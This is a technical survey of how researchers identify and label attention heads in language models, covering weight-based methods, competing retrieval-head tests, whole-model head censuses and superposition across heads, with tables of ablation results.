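A preliminary proposal on an online forum sorts heads by the distribution of their singular values. It covers the dense text models of the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, up to Llama 3.1 405B. The method rescales each head's squared singular values, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide a model's heads into six classes. The average distribution in each class closely fits a gamma curve (a bell-like or decaying shape). But the number six was chosen to make the plots readable, and the algorithm would return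 six classes for almost any data. The classes group similar matrices, but they are not yet head types because nobody has shown that heads in the same class do similar things.

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, did test whether a related statistic predicts function. They use the effective rank, which measures how evenly a head's singular values $\sigma_k$ are distributed:

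$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four singular values give an effective rank of 4 if they are equal, and about 1.2 if one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each. Yang, Shang and colleagues expected heads with a low effective rank to search the whole text for specific content, and heads with a high effective rank to need only the start of the text and recent tokens.

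To test this, they let half of the heads in each layer attend to all tokens and restricted the rest to the first 128 and the most recent 256. The table shows average scores on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks.

| Heads that keep full access | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.7 | 39.1 | 37.9 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 47.6 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Random half | 30.9 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
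| Half with the highest effective rank | 23.3 | 21.5 | 23.5 |

This is good evidence that the heads that need distant text can be identified from their QK weights. It doesn't show that heads fall into two natural types, since the researchers set the 50% share by hand. They also labelled groups of heads with shared keys and values, so a label may not fit every head in its group. The result also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Stable rank, another measure of how concentrated the singular values are, scored only 32.5 in Llama, barely better than random selection.

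### The case for and against weight-based labels

The main advantage of these methods is that their labels, unlike the attention-sink label, don't depend on a sample of text. Two auditors who use the same weights, word lists and cut-offs will get the same relation scores. The methods can also find heads that no one has noticed in a particular task. In GPT-2 small, MAPS recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 other heads that copy names, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups.

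Researchers still have to choose the word lists, and a head whose function the lists don't cover gets no label. If Gould and colleagues had tested only succession, they would have missed L12H0's acronym completion. Comparisons between models also depend on settings such as the larger $k$ used for Llama.

A more basic limitation is that weights don't show when a head is active. L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88. When the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promotes that name in only 23% of cases, compared with 92% when the prompt gives two examples of names being copied. An auditor would need to run the model to find out when the head copies names.

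Vocabulary-based tests also miss heads that work on intermediate representations. In the indirect-object circuit, S-inhibition heads send later heads a signal about a position, which no pair of words can express. Elhelo and Geva expect MAPS to overlook positional functions and idioms, and suggest that it covers early layers poorly because those layers compute general features for later layers to use. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces of different heads, which avoids the vocabulary but doesn't show what the heads do.

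Singular vectors may make it possible to interpret a head without relying on the vocabulary. They can be read as the directions that a head responds to and writes, even if these don't correspond to words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses them to interpret heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. However, it is hard to know what a direction means. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that singular vectors in a toy model came to line up with the model's features. But it notes that researchers can't show this conclusively in a real model unless they already know how the model represents the feature.

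Weights also provide some evidence against labelling single heads at all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's query and key matrices into simpler components without assuming that each belongs to one head. Most components had some weight in every head of their layer, and none was confined to a single head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads compute things jointly, since a component can have weight in a head without doing anything important there. If later tests confirm joint computation, some functions will belong to a whole layer, and a catalogue of individual heads would not describe them well.

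## Retrieval heads and the tests that disagree about them

Retrieval heads find a piece of information in a long prompt and help the model repeat it. Researchers usually identify them by running the model on long texts and recording where each head attends. Several groups have done this with different scoring rules. Some of them used the same model, so their lists can be compared head by head.

### The needle-in-a-haystack score

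*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieval heads using the needle-in-a-haystack task. The experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. For example, the needle might be a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model must not already know the answer, so that a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

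As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if that token occurs in the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on it there. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ gets credit, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head credited with nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model (three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions). They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. Induction heads also copy from earlier text, but in response to a repeated token rather than a question.

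In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold of 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The remaining quarter to half scored between 0 and 0.1, so a lower threshold could greatly increase the number that pass. Heads above the threshold also differ in how consistently they work. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads got credit for at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to some needles or some parts of a needle.

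Fine-tuned models kept the same retrieval heads as their base model. Their scores correlated with the base model's at above 0.8, whether the further training was for longer texts or for chat. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training recipes. But head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so the low correlation isn't evidence that the families have different kinds of retrieval heads.

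Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle task fell below 50, while masking random other heads did much less damage. As more heads were masked, the models first left out part of the needle, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park, and later made up fluent but wrong answers. Masking also made Mistral-7B worse at answering questions about a news article and at reasoning step by step, but it hardly affected questions that the model answered directly from memory.

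### Retrieval and streaming heads

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "retrieval head" for a broader category, defined as part of a method for saving memory. A model normally stores keys and values for every earlier token, which for Llama-3-8B takes at least 137 GB at a million tokens. Many heads, called "streaming heads", mostly attend to the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, and to the most recent ones, so the model can discard their keys and values for the tokens in between. A head counts as a retrieval head if restricting it to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output.

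To find such heads, Xiao and colleagues gave each one a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its restricted output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{streaming attention}.$$

Streaming attention covered the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Training changed only the gates and left the model frozen, using long texts with ten hidden passkeys of 32 words each. It penalised open gates, as well as any change in the model's final hidden state while the model recalled the passkeys. A gate therefore stays open only if recalling the passkeys depends on that head attending to the middle of the text.

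Xiao and colleagues kept full attention for 25% of heads in Llama-2-7B and for 50% in Llama-3 and Mistral models. These shares are much higher than the 5% in Wu and colleagues' study, but they measure something different, because Xiao and colleagues chose them as a memory budget and used a criterion that covers any use of distant text, not just copying. In Llama-3-8B, each label also applies to a group of four heads that share keys and values. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the trained gates only to rank heads, which avoids deciding how many count as retrieval heads.

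### Relevance, contrast and output

A head that locates the right passage without copying from it would fail Wu and colleagues' test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure how much attention flows from the question to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^{*}} a_{i,j}.$$

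Here $q$ is the set of token positions in the question, $D^{*}$ the set of positions in the relevant documents, and $a_{i,j}$ the head's attention from $i$ to $j$. A score of 0.3 means 30% of the attention from the question's tokens goes to the relevant documents. QRHeads are the heads with the highest scores.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 QRHeads include only eight of the top 32 needle heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.14), compared with about one expected by chance. Random variation in the data can't explain why the lists differ, because three separate samples of 128 questions gave top-64 lists that shared 50 to 57 heads in the two models tested. Masking the 32 QRHeads made Llama fail the needle task almost completely, while masking the 32 needle heads did much less harm, so the needle score missed heads that mattered more for that task.

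Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, point out that a head can have a high QRscore and attend even more to irrelevant documents. Their contrastive (CoRe) score compares the attention on the relevant document, $s^{+}$, with the attention on each distractor, $s^{-}_i$:

$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{e^{s^{+}/t}}{e^{s^{+}/t} + \sum_i e^{s^{-}_i/t}}.$$

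The constant $t$, set to 0.1 for Llama, controls how sharply the score responds to differences in attention. Suppose head A places 0.3 of its attention on the relevant document and 0.5 on a single distractor, while head B places 0.1 on the relevant document and 0.01 on the distractor. Head A has the higher QRscore, but its CoRe score is 0.12, compared with 0.71 for head B.

Tran, Li and colleagues list the top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B under all three tests:

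| Test | Top eight heads |
|---|---|
| Needle | L15H30, L27H7, L8H1, L16H1, L24H27, L16H20, L5H8, L16H23 |
| QRscore | L13H18, L14H13, L13H1, L20H14, L14H29, L16H1, L14H22, L17H29 |
| CoRe | L13H18, L13H1, L14H13, L13H21, L14H31, L13H13, L8H11, L14H20 |

No needle head is on the CoRe list, and only L16H1 is on both the needle and QR lists. The QR and CoRe lists share their top three heads and no others. Again, sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, since two independent samples of questions gave CoRe lists that shared 7.3 of eight heads on average. In Mistral-7B the lists overlap a little more, and one head, L18H0, is on all three.

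The tests agree fairly well on a broad pool of heads, but not on which are the best. Among the top 32 heads in Llama, the CoRe list shares 16 with the needle list and 27 with the QR list. The choice of test also made little difference when Tran, Li and colleagues used the attention of eight Llama heads to rank search results. The average score was 52.1 with CoRe heads, 51.3 with QRHeads and 50.0 with needle heads, compared with 50.2 using all heads.

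All three tests measure only attention. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also measure what a head writes. Their test questions require an inference, so a useful head might attend to *Eiffel Tower* but raise the logit of *Yuki*, the name of a character. They add up a head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit from positions in the needle, then subtract the average contribution from stretches of the same length elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads by this score reduced answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 needle heads reduced it to 0.292.

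When Gema and colleagues replaced the output with plain attention but kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text, quality still fell to 0.148. About half of the improvement over the needle score therefore came from that comparison rather than from measuring output. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention version did more damage than the full version.

Studies also disagree about when to measure attention. Zhang and colleagues got better results from measuring attention while the model reads the question than from measuring copying while it answers. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) found the opposite in four models that locate objects in images. Ablating heads did more damage when the researchers chose them by their attention during the answer.

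### One ability, two lists

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) is the clearest example of a solid causal result paired with an unreliable list of heads. The needle was "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters. At the point where the answer begins, Bayram counted how often each head's strongest attention fell anywhere in the needle, again with a threshold of 0.1. This test classified 42 heads as retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B (4.1% of all its heads), 47 in Llama-3.1-8B (4.6%), 59 in Qwen2.5-7B (7.5%) and 87 in OLMo-2-7B (8.5%).

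Masking the 87 heads in OLMo reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen, masking 58 heads (the count varies slightly between runs) lowered accuracy only to 0.58, and masking random heads again made no difference.

Bayram also scored heads with a stricter test, which measures attention from the tokens of the correct answer back to the needle. The two tests' lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 in OLMo and only 0.22 in Qwen. If two lists of $n$ heads share $s$, they contain $2n - s$ distinct heads, so

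$$J = \frac{s}{2n-s}, \qquad s = \frac{2nJ}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 59 \times 0.22}{1.22} \approx 21.$$

With two lists of 59 heads, about 21 are on both. Chance would give about four, so the tests do detect something in common. But the other test would not label most of the heads on either list, about 38 of the 59.

Both lists still identify heads that the model needs. These models encode position by rotating query and key vectors, and the dimensions that rotate most slowly help to distinguish distant positions. Bayram also zeroed these slowest dimensions in the top half of each list. In Qwen, the top halves of the two lists had an overlap of only 0.14, but zeroing the slowest dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.925 more than zeroing the fastest with the first list, and by 1.0 more with the second.

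This is possible if many heads do the same thing. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, 12 of which each add 1 to the right token's logit, and it answers correctly whenever the total is at least 7. Removing any one of the 12 leaves a total of 11, so no single head is necessary. If one test lists six of the 12 and another test lists the other six, the lists share no heads, but removing either leaves a total of 6, and the model fails. Six heads chosen at random would rarely include any of the 12. A list could also include 50 useless heads and still pass the ablation test, as long as it contained six useful ones.

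Several results fit this picture. Bayram found that zeroing the slow dimensions in 30% of Qwen2.5-14B's retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only 0.045, but zeroing them in half of the heads lowered it by 0.585, and in all of them by 0.975. In OLMo, zeroing some dimensions of one head at a time had no effect. Gema and colleagues found that only two or three of their top ten heads were also in the top ten by activation patching, and describe their heads as important collectively rather than individually.

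Another possible explanation is that the heads on both lists do nearly all the retrieval and the rest were listed by accident. Removing only the shared heads, and then only the others, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the shared heads are enough for retrieval, a catalogue could list only those.

Until someone does this, a catalogue can state with some confidence that a model has retrieval heads, but an entry for a single head means little unless it gives the test, texts and cut-off used. A more useful catalogue would record each head's score under several tests and what happened when researchers removed a stated group of heads. Heads that rank highly under every test, such as L18H0 in Mistral, are the safest to name. Disabling the listed heads does not necessarily disable the ability, since Qwen still found the passphrase in 58% of cases without them. Rankings of heads also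 disagree in audio models, as a later section describes.

Even the number of retrieval heads can change greatly as a model trains. In checkpoints from the first stage of OLMo-2's training, Bayram counted about 100 at first and 300 to 449 later, but the finished model has 87. Either most of these heads stopped qualifying during later training, which would conflict with the stability that Wu and colleagues found, or the checkpoint counts aren't comparable with the finished model's count.

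### When different lists mean different functions

Two tests can also have a small overlap because they measure different abilities. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, adapted the needle score to text inside pictures. They use the term "OCR heads" (for optical character recognition) for the heads that pass. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the overlap between OCR heads and ordinary retrieval heads was 0.347, higher than the overlap between Bayram's two tests in Qwen2.5-7B.

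But the two kinds of head matter for different tasks. The table shows scores for Qwen2-VL-7B after Baek and colleagues masked 20 heads of each kind.

| Task | No masking | OCR heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about document images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |
| Questions about plain text | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 |

Each group matters more for its own task, which is good evidence that they are two types. The overlap figure alone would have been misleading, so anyone who proposes splitting a type needs this kind of experiment.

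Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) propose another split in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They first ran the ordinary needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. In the three models they tested, 42% to 58% of the retrieval heads passed in all five languages. They set the threshold at 0.01, a tenth of Wu and colleagues' value, and found that 183 of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B (18%) passed in at least one language.

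They then put the needle in one language, usually English, and asked for the answer in another. A **retrieval-transition head** attends most strongly to the source word that corresponds to the word the model is writing. A second language model matched the words, and its matches agreed only moderately with human ones (precision 0.67, recall 0.89). In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 transition heads included between zero and six of the top 15 retrieval heads, depending on the language. About half of the top 50 overlapped. The strongest transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few.

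Masking 25 transition heads lowered Llama's accuracy on two sets of reasoning problems by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for masking 25 retrieval heads. On school mathematics in English, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 3.6% without the transition heads and to 56.0% without the retrieval heads. Each problem used only one language, so the model didn't need to translate anything in the prompt. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model reasons in an internal representation close to English and needs transition heads to turn the result into words.

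A simpler possibility is that many of these heads are important for producing text of any kind. With transition heads masked, Qwen often produced nonsense or repeated itself. Among German questions it got wrong under both kinds of masking, this happened in 64% of cases with transition heads masked and 13% with retrieval heads masked. Unlike in the OCR experiment, masking one type of head did more damage throughout: masking transition heads caused a larger average drop than masking retrieval heads on all four benchmarks in both models. The results show that the cross-language test finds important heads, but not yet that those heads specialise in moving between languages.

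## Three attempts to label every head in a model

Most of the studies described so far searched for heads that do a particular job and left the others unlabelled. A full catalogue would have to cover every head. Three studies, each using a different kind of evidence, have tried this in models with 16, 144 and 1,024 heads.

### Sixteen heads and a lenient rule

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They labelled most of its heads in three steps:

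1. They mean-ablated one head at a time and, in 100,000 samples of training text, picked out the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most.
2. They checked each of these tokens against four patterns and recorded the first that fitted. In order, the patterns were induction, brackets (any pair that has to be closed, including quotation marks and "neither … nor"), skip n-grams (set phrases with a gap, such as "prevent … from") and n-grams (set phrases without a gap).
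3. The head took the label of whichever pattern explained the most tokens.

A head takes the label of its most common identified pattern, even if that pattern isn't a majority. In the paper's example, a head with 30% bracket tokens, 20% n-grams, 10% skip n-grams and 40% unexplained would count as a bracket head. The researchers acknowledge that a pattern they hadn't thought of could explain the unexplained 40%, so they also read through the tokens by hand.

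The paper classifies two heads as previous-token heads, two as induction heads and one as a head that attends almost entirely to the current token. The other 11 are "multigram heads", which predict memorised phrases, and three of these specialise in brackets. Brackets explained 98% of the affected tokens for L1H5, but only 43.2% for L1H3 and 23.4% for L0H7. If the bracket label required half of the tokens, only L1H5 would keep it. The percentages also depend on the order of the checks, because the paper treats brackets as a special case of skip n-grams and counts a token that fits both only as a bracket.

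The researchers read L0H7's unexplained tokens and found that many involved delimiters the automatic check had missed. Most of the rest looked like skip n-grams. The label is reasonable, but it depends as much on human judgement as on the rule.

The paper's main contribution is a separate measure, the refined local learning coefficient. It captures how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in one head's weights:

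$$\hat\lambda_h = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w_h)] - \ell(w_h^{*})\right).$$

Here $w_h^{*}$ is the head's trained weights and $\ell$ is the loss when the rest of the model stays fixed. The expectation is an average over nearby settings of the head's weights that counts low-loss settings more heavily. The constant $n\beta$ is 30, so if nearby settings raise the loss by 0.2 on average, the coefficient is 6. A low value means many settings work about equally well, which suggests the head does something simple.

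Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked this number through training and used a clustering algorithm to group heads with similar curves. In layer 1, the two induction heads separated cleanly from the six multigram heads. In layer 0, sorting the heads into two groups put the multigram head L0H0 with the previous-token and current-token heads, and separating them took more groups. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, so the test wasn't blind. But the curves don't use the four patterns, and the agreement between two different methods is decent evidence that the broad types are real in this model.

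The coefficient also distinguished between heads of the same type. The two induction heads had nearly the same value on general text, but L1H6 had a clearly higher value on computer code. Ablation results were consistent with this, as L1H6 mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

### GPT-2 small, read through sparse autoencoders

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and trained a sparse autoencoder to break the result into recurring directions, or features. Each feature $d_i$ therefore has a slice for every head, and the length of the slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

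$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

If one head's slice is five times as long as each of the other eleven, its share is 5/16, or 31%. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest share and looked for a common theme in the text that activated them.

They checked the method against heads that other people had already studied, most of which the annotator didn't know about in advance. All ten features of L6H9 were induction features, and all ten of L4H11 concerned the previous token. Eight of L3H0's ten features detected duplicates, which supports the head's original label, though Balogh later reclassified it. Some heads from the indirect-object circuit showed no sign of their role in it. This may not be a failure of the method, because that role could be a small part of what these heads do on ordinary text.

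The features may also explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. L5H1's features responded mostly when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before (*A B C … A B*, so *C* comes next), whereas a single repeated token was enough for L5H5's. Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the autoencoder. On random tokens, L5H1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the repeated stretch was two tokens or longer, while L5H5 already scored 0.7 with one. When they changed a token in real examples of long repeats so that only one token still matched, L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

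L5H1 therefore behaves like an n-gram induction head, a variant that the standard prefix-matching test can't tell apart from the ordinary kind.

### Do 90% of heads have several jobs?

All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions. The figure is a lower bound because ten features are a small sample, and a head that appears to have one function may have others.

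The estimate could also be too high. The annotator may have missed an abstract theme that unites a head's features, and the autoencoder may have learned some misleading features. The standard for counting a head as having a single role was also strict. An interim write-up of the same work describes L5H10, whose ten features all track what the text is about. The annotator counted it as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but one could equally call it a general "context" head. The write-up lists another eight heads with only one or two features that didn't fit, and four with exactly two themes. Adding these 12 to the original 14 gives 26 heads, or 18%, with one or two recognisable roles.

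The researchers used ablation to confirm that one head, L10H2, is polysemantic. Its features included copying a digit (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. L10H2 is also listed as a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit, so researchers using different methods have found at least three roles for it. For the other heads, the evidence is one person's reading of ten features per head.

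### What 1,024 heads attend to

The largest of the three studies comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), an engineering project to let existing models read texts longer than their limit. Oskin first surveyed what the heads in Mistral-7B attend to, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. At 102,400 positions, Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations according to where it landed, for example on the previous token or on the token that induction would pick.

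Attention sinks received 60% of all attention, with 84% at layer 2 and 35% to 39% at layers 0 and 13. Oskin's broad definition of a sink covers the start marker, the first 64 positions of a passage, line breaks and any token that receives more than 5% of the passage's attention, so the figure may include some ordinary attention to content. The median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of positions, but a quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6% of positions. Most heads are therefore rarely switched off completely. In layers 0 and 8, spreading a head's sink attention over the latest 64 tokens did more harm than removing the head, which suggests that sinks also protect the model from noise.

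The table shows where the other 40% went.

| Where the attention landed | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% |
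| Sentence starts, numbers, brackets and similar | 5.8% |

About half of this attention stays within 64 tokens. Induction, the best-understood head function, accounts for under 4%. Attention to distant function words doesn't fit any of the twelve operations, and Oskin thinks these words work much like sinks.

For the median head, the main operation received only 23% of non-sink attention. Oskin classified one head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. How many heads these measurements would add to a catalogue depends on the labelling rule. A rule that needs only a plurality, like the one for the 16-head model, would label every head by its main operation: 490 as "distant content", 214 as "previous token", 208 as "17 to 64 tokens back", 69 as "current token" and 43 as something else.

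The result also depends on how finely one divides the operations:

| Categories | Near-pure | Mixed | Spread more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve operations | 1 | 18 | 1,005 |
| Twelve operations plus distant function words | 1 | 91 | 932 |
| Four broad families | 191 | 159 | 674 |

Heads tend to spread their attention smoothly over distance, so a border between eight and nine tokens back splits one behaviour into two categories. Merging the categories for nearby tokens seems a fair way to remove these borders, and 191 heads then count as near-pure local heads. But the 674 heads that attend both to nearby tokens and to distant content and function words are still mixtures, so most heads remain mixtures even under the most generous count.

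One weakness is that the categories differ greatly in size and the shares have no baseline. At position 1,500, about 96% of the earlier tokens are at least 65 tokens back, so a head that spread its attention evenly would count as a distant reader. Some of the 490 "distant content" heads may have no preference for distant content. Pande and colleagues avoided this problem in BERT by dividing by the average attention on all tokens.

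The census measures only attention, and Oskin ablated no heads, but one follow-up test gives some evidence of function. Oskin picked 16 heads that read from an earlier occurrence of the current token, then predicted that the token after that occurrence would come next. Adding this rule to a simple word predictor raised its agreement with Mistral by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 when the best rule without attention chose the occurrence. When Oskin repeated the selection on the other half of the novels, 13 of the 16 heads were the same. One of them is L18H0, the head that ranked in the top eight on all three retrieval tests in Mistral-7B, though the studies may have used different versions of the model.

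The census also covers long and short induction. In Mistral-7B, 107 heads gave an induction target at least three times the attention they usually give a token at that distance, after a match of only one token. For 101 of them, this preference grew by a factor of at least 1.5 when the match was longer. The difference between L5H1 and L5H5 may therefore be one of degree, which a catalogue could record as a number without adding a new type.

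### Dormant heads

Whether a head looks inactive can depend on the text used to test it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes L16H26 in Llama-2-7B, which acts as an attention sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. A census based on novels would probably list such a head as inactive.

Attention weights can also be a poor guide to whether a head is inactive, because a head might attend to ordinary words and still write almost nothing if their value vectors are small. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore also scores heads by their value vectors and outputs. It tests each definition by zeroing all the heads that meet it together and running the model on a benchmark. If the heads are inactive, the score should hardly change. This is a better test than removing one head at a time, because a backup head can hide the loss of a single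 head. But the result applies only to the benchmark's kind of text, so an entry that calls a head dormant should name the texts used to test it.

### One function across several heads

Polysemantic heads are a manageable problem for catalogues, since an entry can list several functions. A function that no single head performs is harder to catalogue. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this **attention superposition**. They hypothesize that a layer performs many small operations, each moving one kind of information between certain tokens. An operation can be spread over several heads, each of which can also take part in other operations. They cite an earlier demonstration in which researchers built an example with five operations spread over two heads.

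He and colleagues cite the study of GPT-2 small as evidence from real models, but they misread it when they say it failed to interpret more than 90% of heads. The study found several roles in most of these heads, and a head with several roles may still be interpretable.

Their own evidence comes from Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each simple head can write in only one direction, and only a few are active at any token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 simple heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 are active per token.

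Many of these units are narrow versions of known head types. One performs induction only for the word *you*, and draws about equally on L5H0 and L5H7 of Pythia-160M, both of which are induction heads. Others complete acronyms, predict the next number, suppress copies or act as sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of units for arithmetic. When the model reads "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

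To measure superposition, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. For about half of the units, one head was enough. A quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. (The main text puts the share spread over several heads at 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown in the appendix.)

These figures describe the replacement layer, which may divide the computation differently from the model. The units also aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share the weights that determine where they attend. He et al. tried to make this part of each unit smaller, but the replacement layer became less accurate.

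*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides more direct evidence, from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's weight components extend over all the heads of a layer, but this finding was only suggestive, so the researchers tested one behaviour causally. L1H1 looks like a standard previous-token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token. The largest component of the layer's query weights was active on 97% of tokens. When the researchers removed it, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. A catalogue could correctly list L1H1 as the layer's previous-token head, but removing only that head would leave much of the mechanism in place.

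### Finer units than heads

Several other methods keep the model's heads but explain their attention in smaller pieces. If the residual vector at each position is a sum of features, with $f_a(i)$ the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $d_a$ its direction, then the attention score before scaling is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a W_{QK}\, d_b^{\top}.$$

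For an induction head, one of the large terms might pair "the current token is *jar*" at the reading position with "the previous token was *jar*" at the position it attends to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic explain attention patterns this way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), and add the results to attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached a particular output. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues look for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also covers the head's output, and describes the head's behaviour as a weighted list of rules. Each rule pairs a feature from earlier in the text with one at the current position and gives their effect on what comes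 next.

Kissane and colleagues have already used finer units to answer a question that analysis by heads left open. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about which position to avoid, but it wasn't clear how the model represents that position. The researchers found three relevant features in layer 5, which suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word *and*. To test this, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra filler text but preserved the order around *and*, 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was replacing *and* with *alongside*, 43% remained.

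### The case for keeping heads

Heads suit a shared catalogue because the architecture fixes them. Two auditors who open the same model will agree on which weights make up L8H10, even if they disagree about what it does. The units that a sparse autoencoder or Lorsa finds depend on its training and on how many units it is allowed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested how much this matters for its own method and for transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with simpler units. The number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed. With the paper's own method, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold range of settings, so at least one decomposition may produce a list of stable length.

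One can also remove a head from a model exactly, whereas most decompositions only approximate what they replace. When Kissane and colleagues substituted their autoencoders' reconstructions for GPT-2 small's attention outputs, the reconstructions kept 76% to 99% of the benefit that the real outputs provide over outputs of zero, depending on the layer. An auditor who found nothing suspicious among the features would still not know what was in the part that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

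Some functions are performed mostly by one head. L1H5 in the 16-head model and the successor head in Pythia-1.4B are clear examples, and about half of the Lorsa units trace back to a single head. Even heads that share a mechanism for selecting which tokens to attend to may carry different information. In the 67-million-parameter model, the heads that attended to recent tokens read from largely separate parts of the residual stream, though the evidence was weak.

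Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and its Lorsa replacement has about a million, most of which are never active. An annotator can read ten features for each of 144 heads, but a catalogue of the Lorsa heads would have to rely on automatic labelling.

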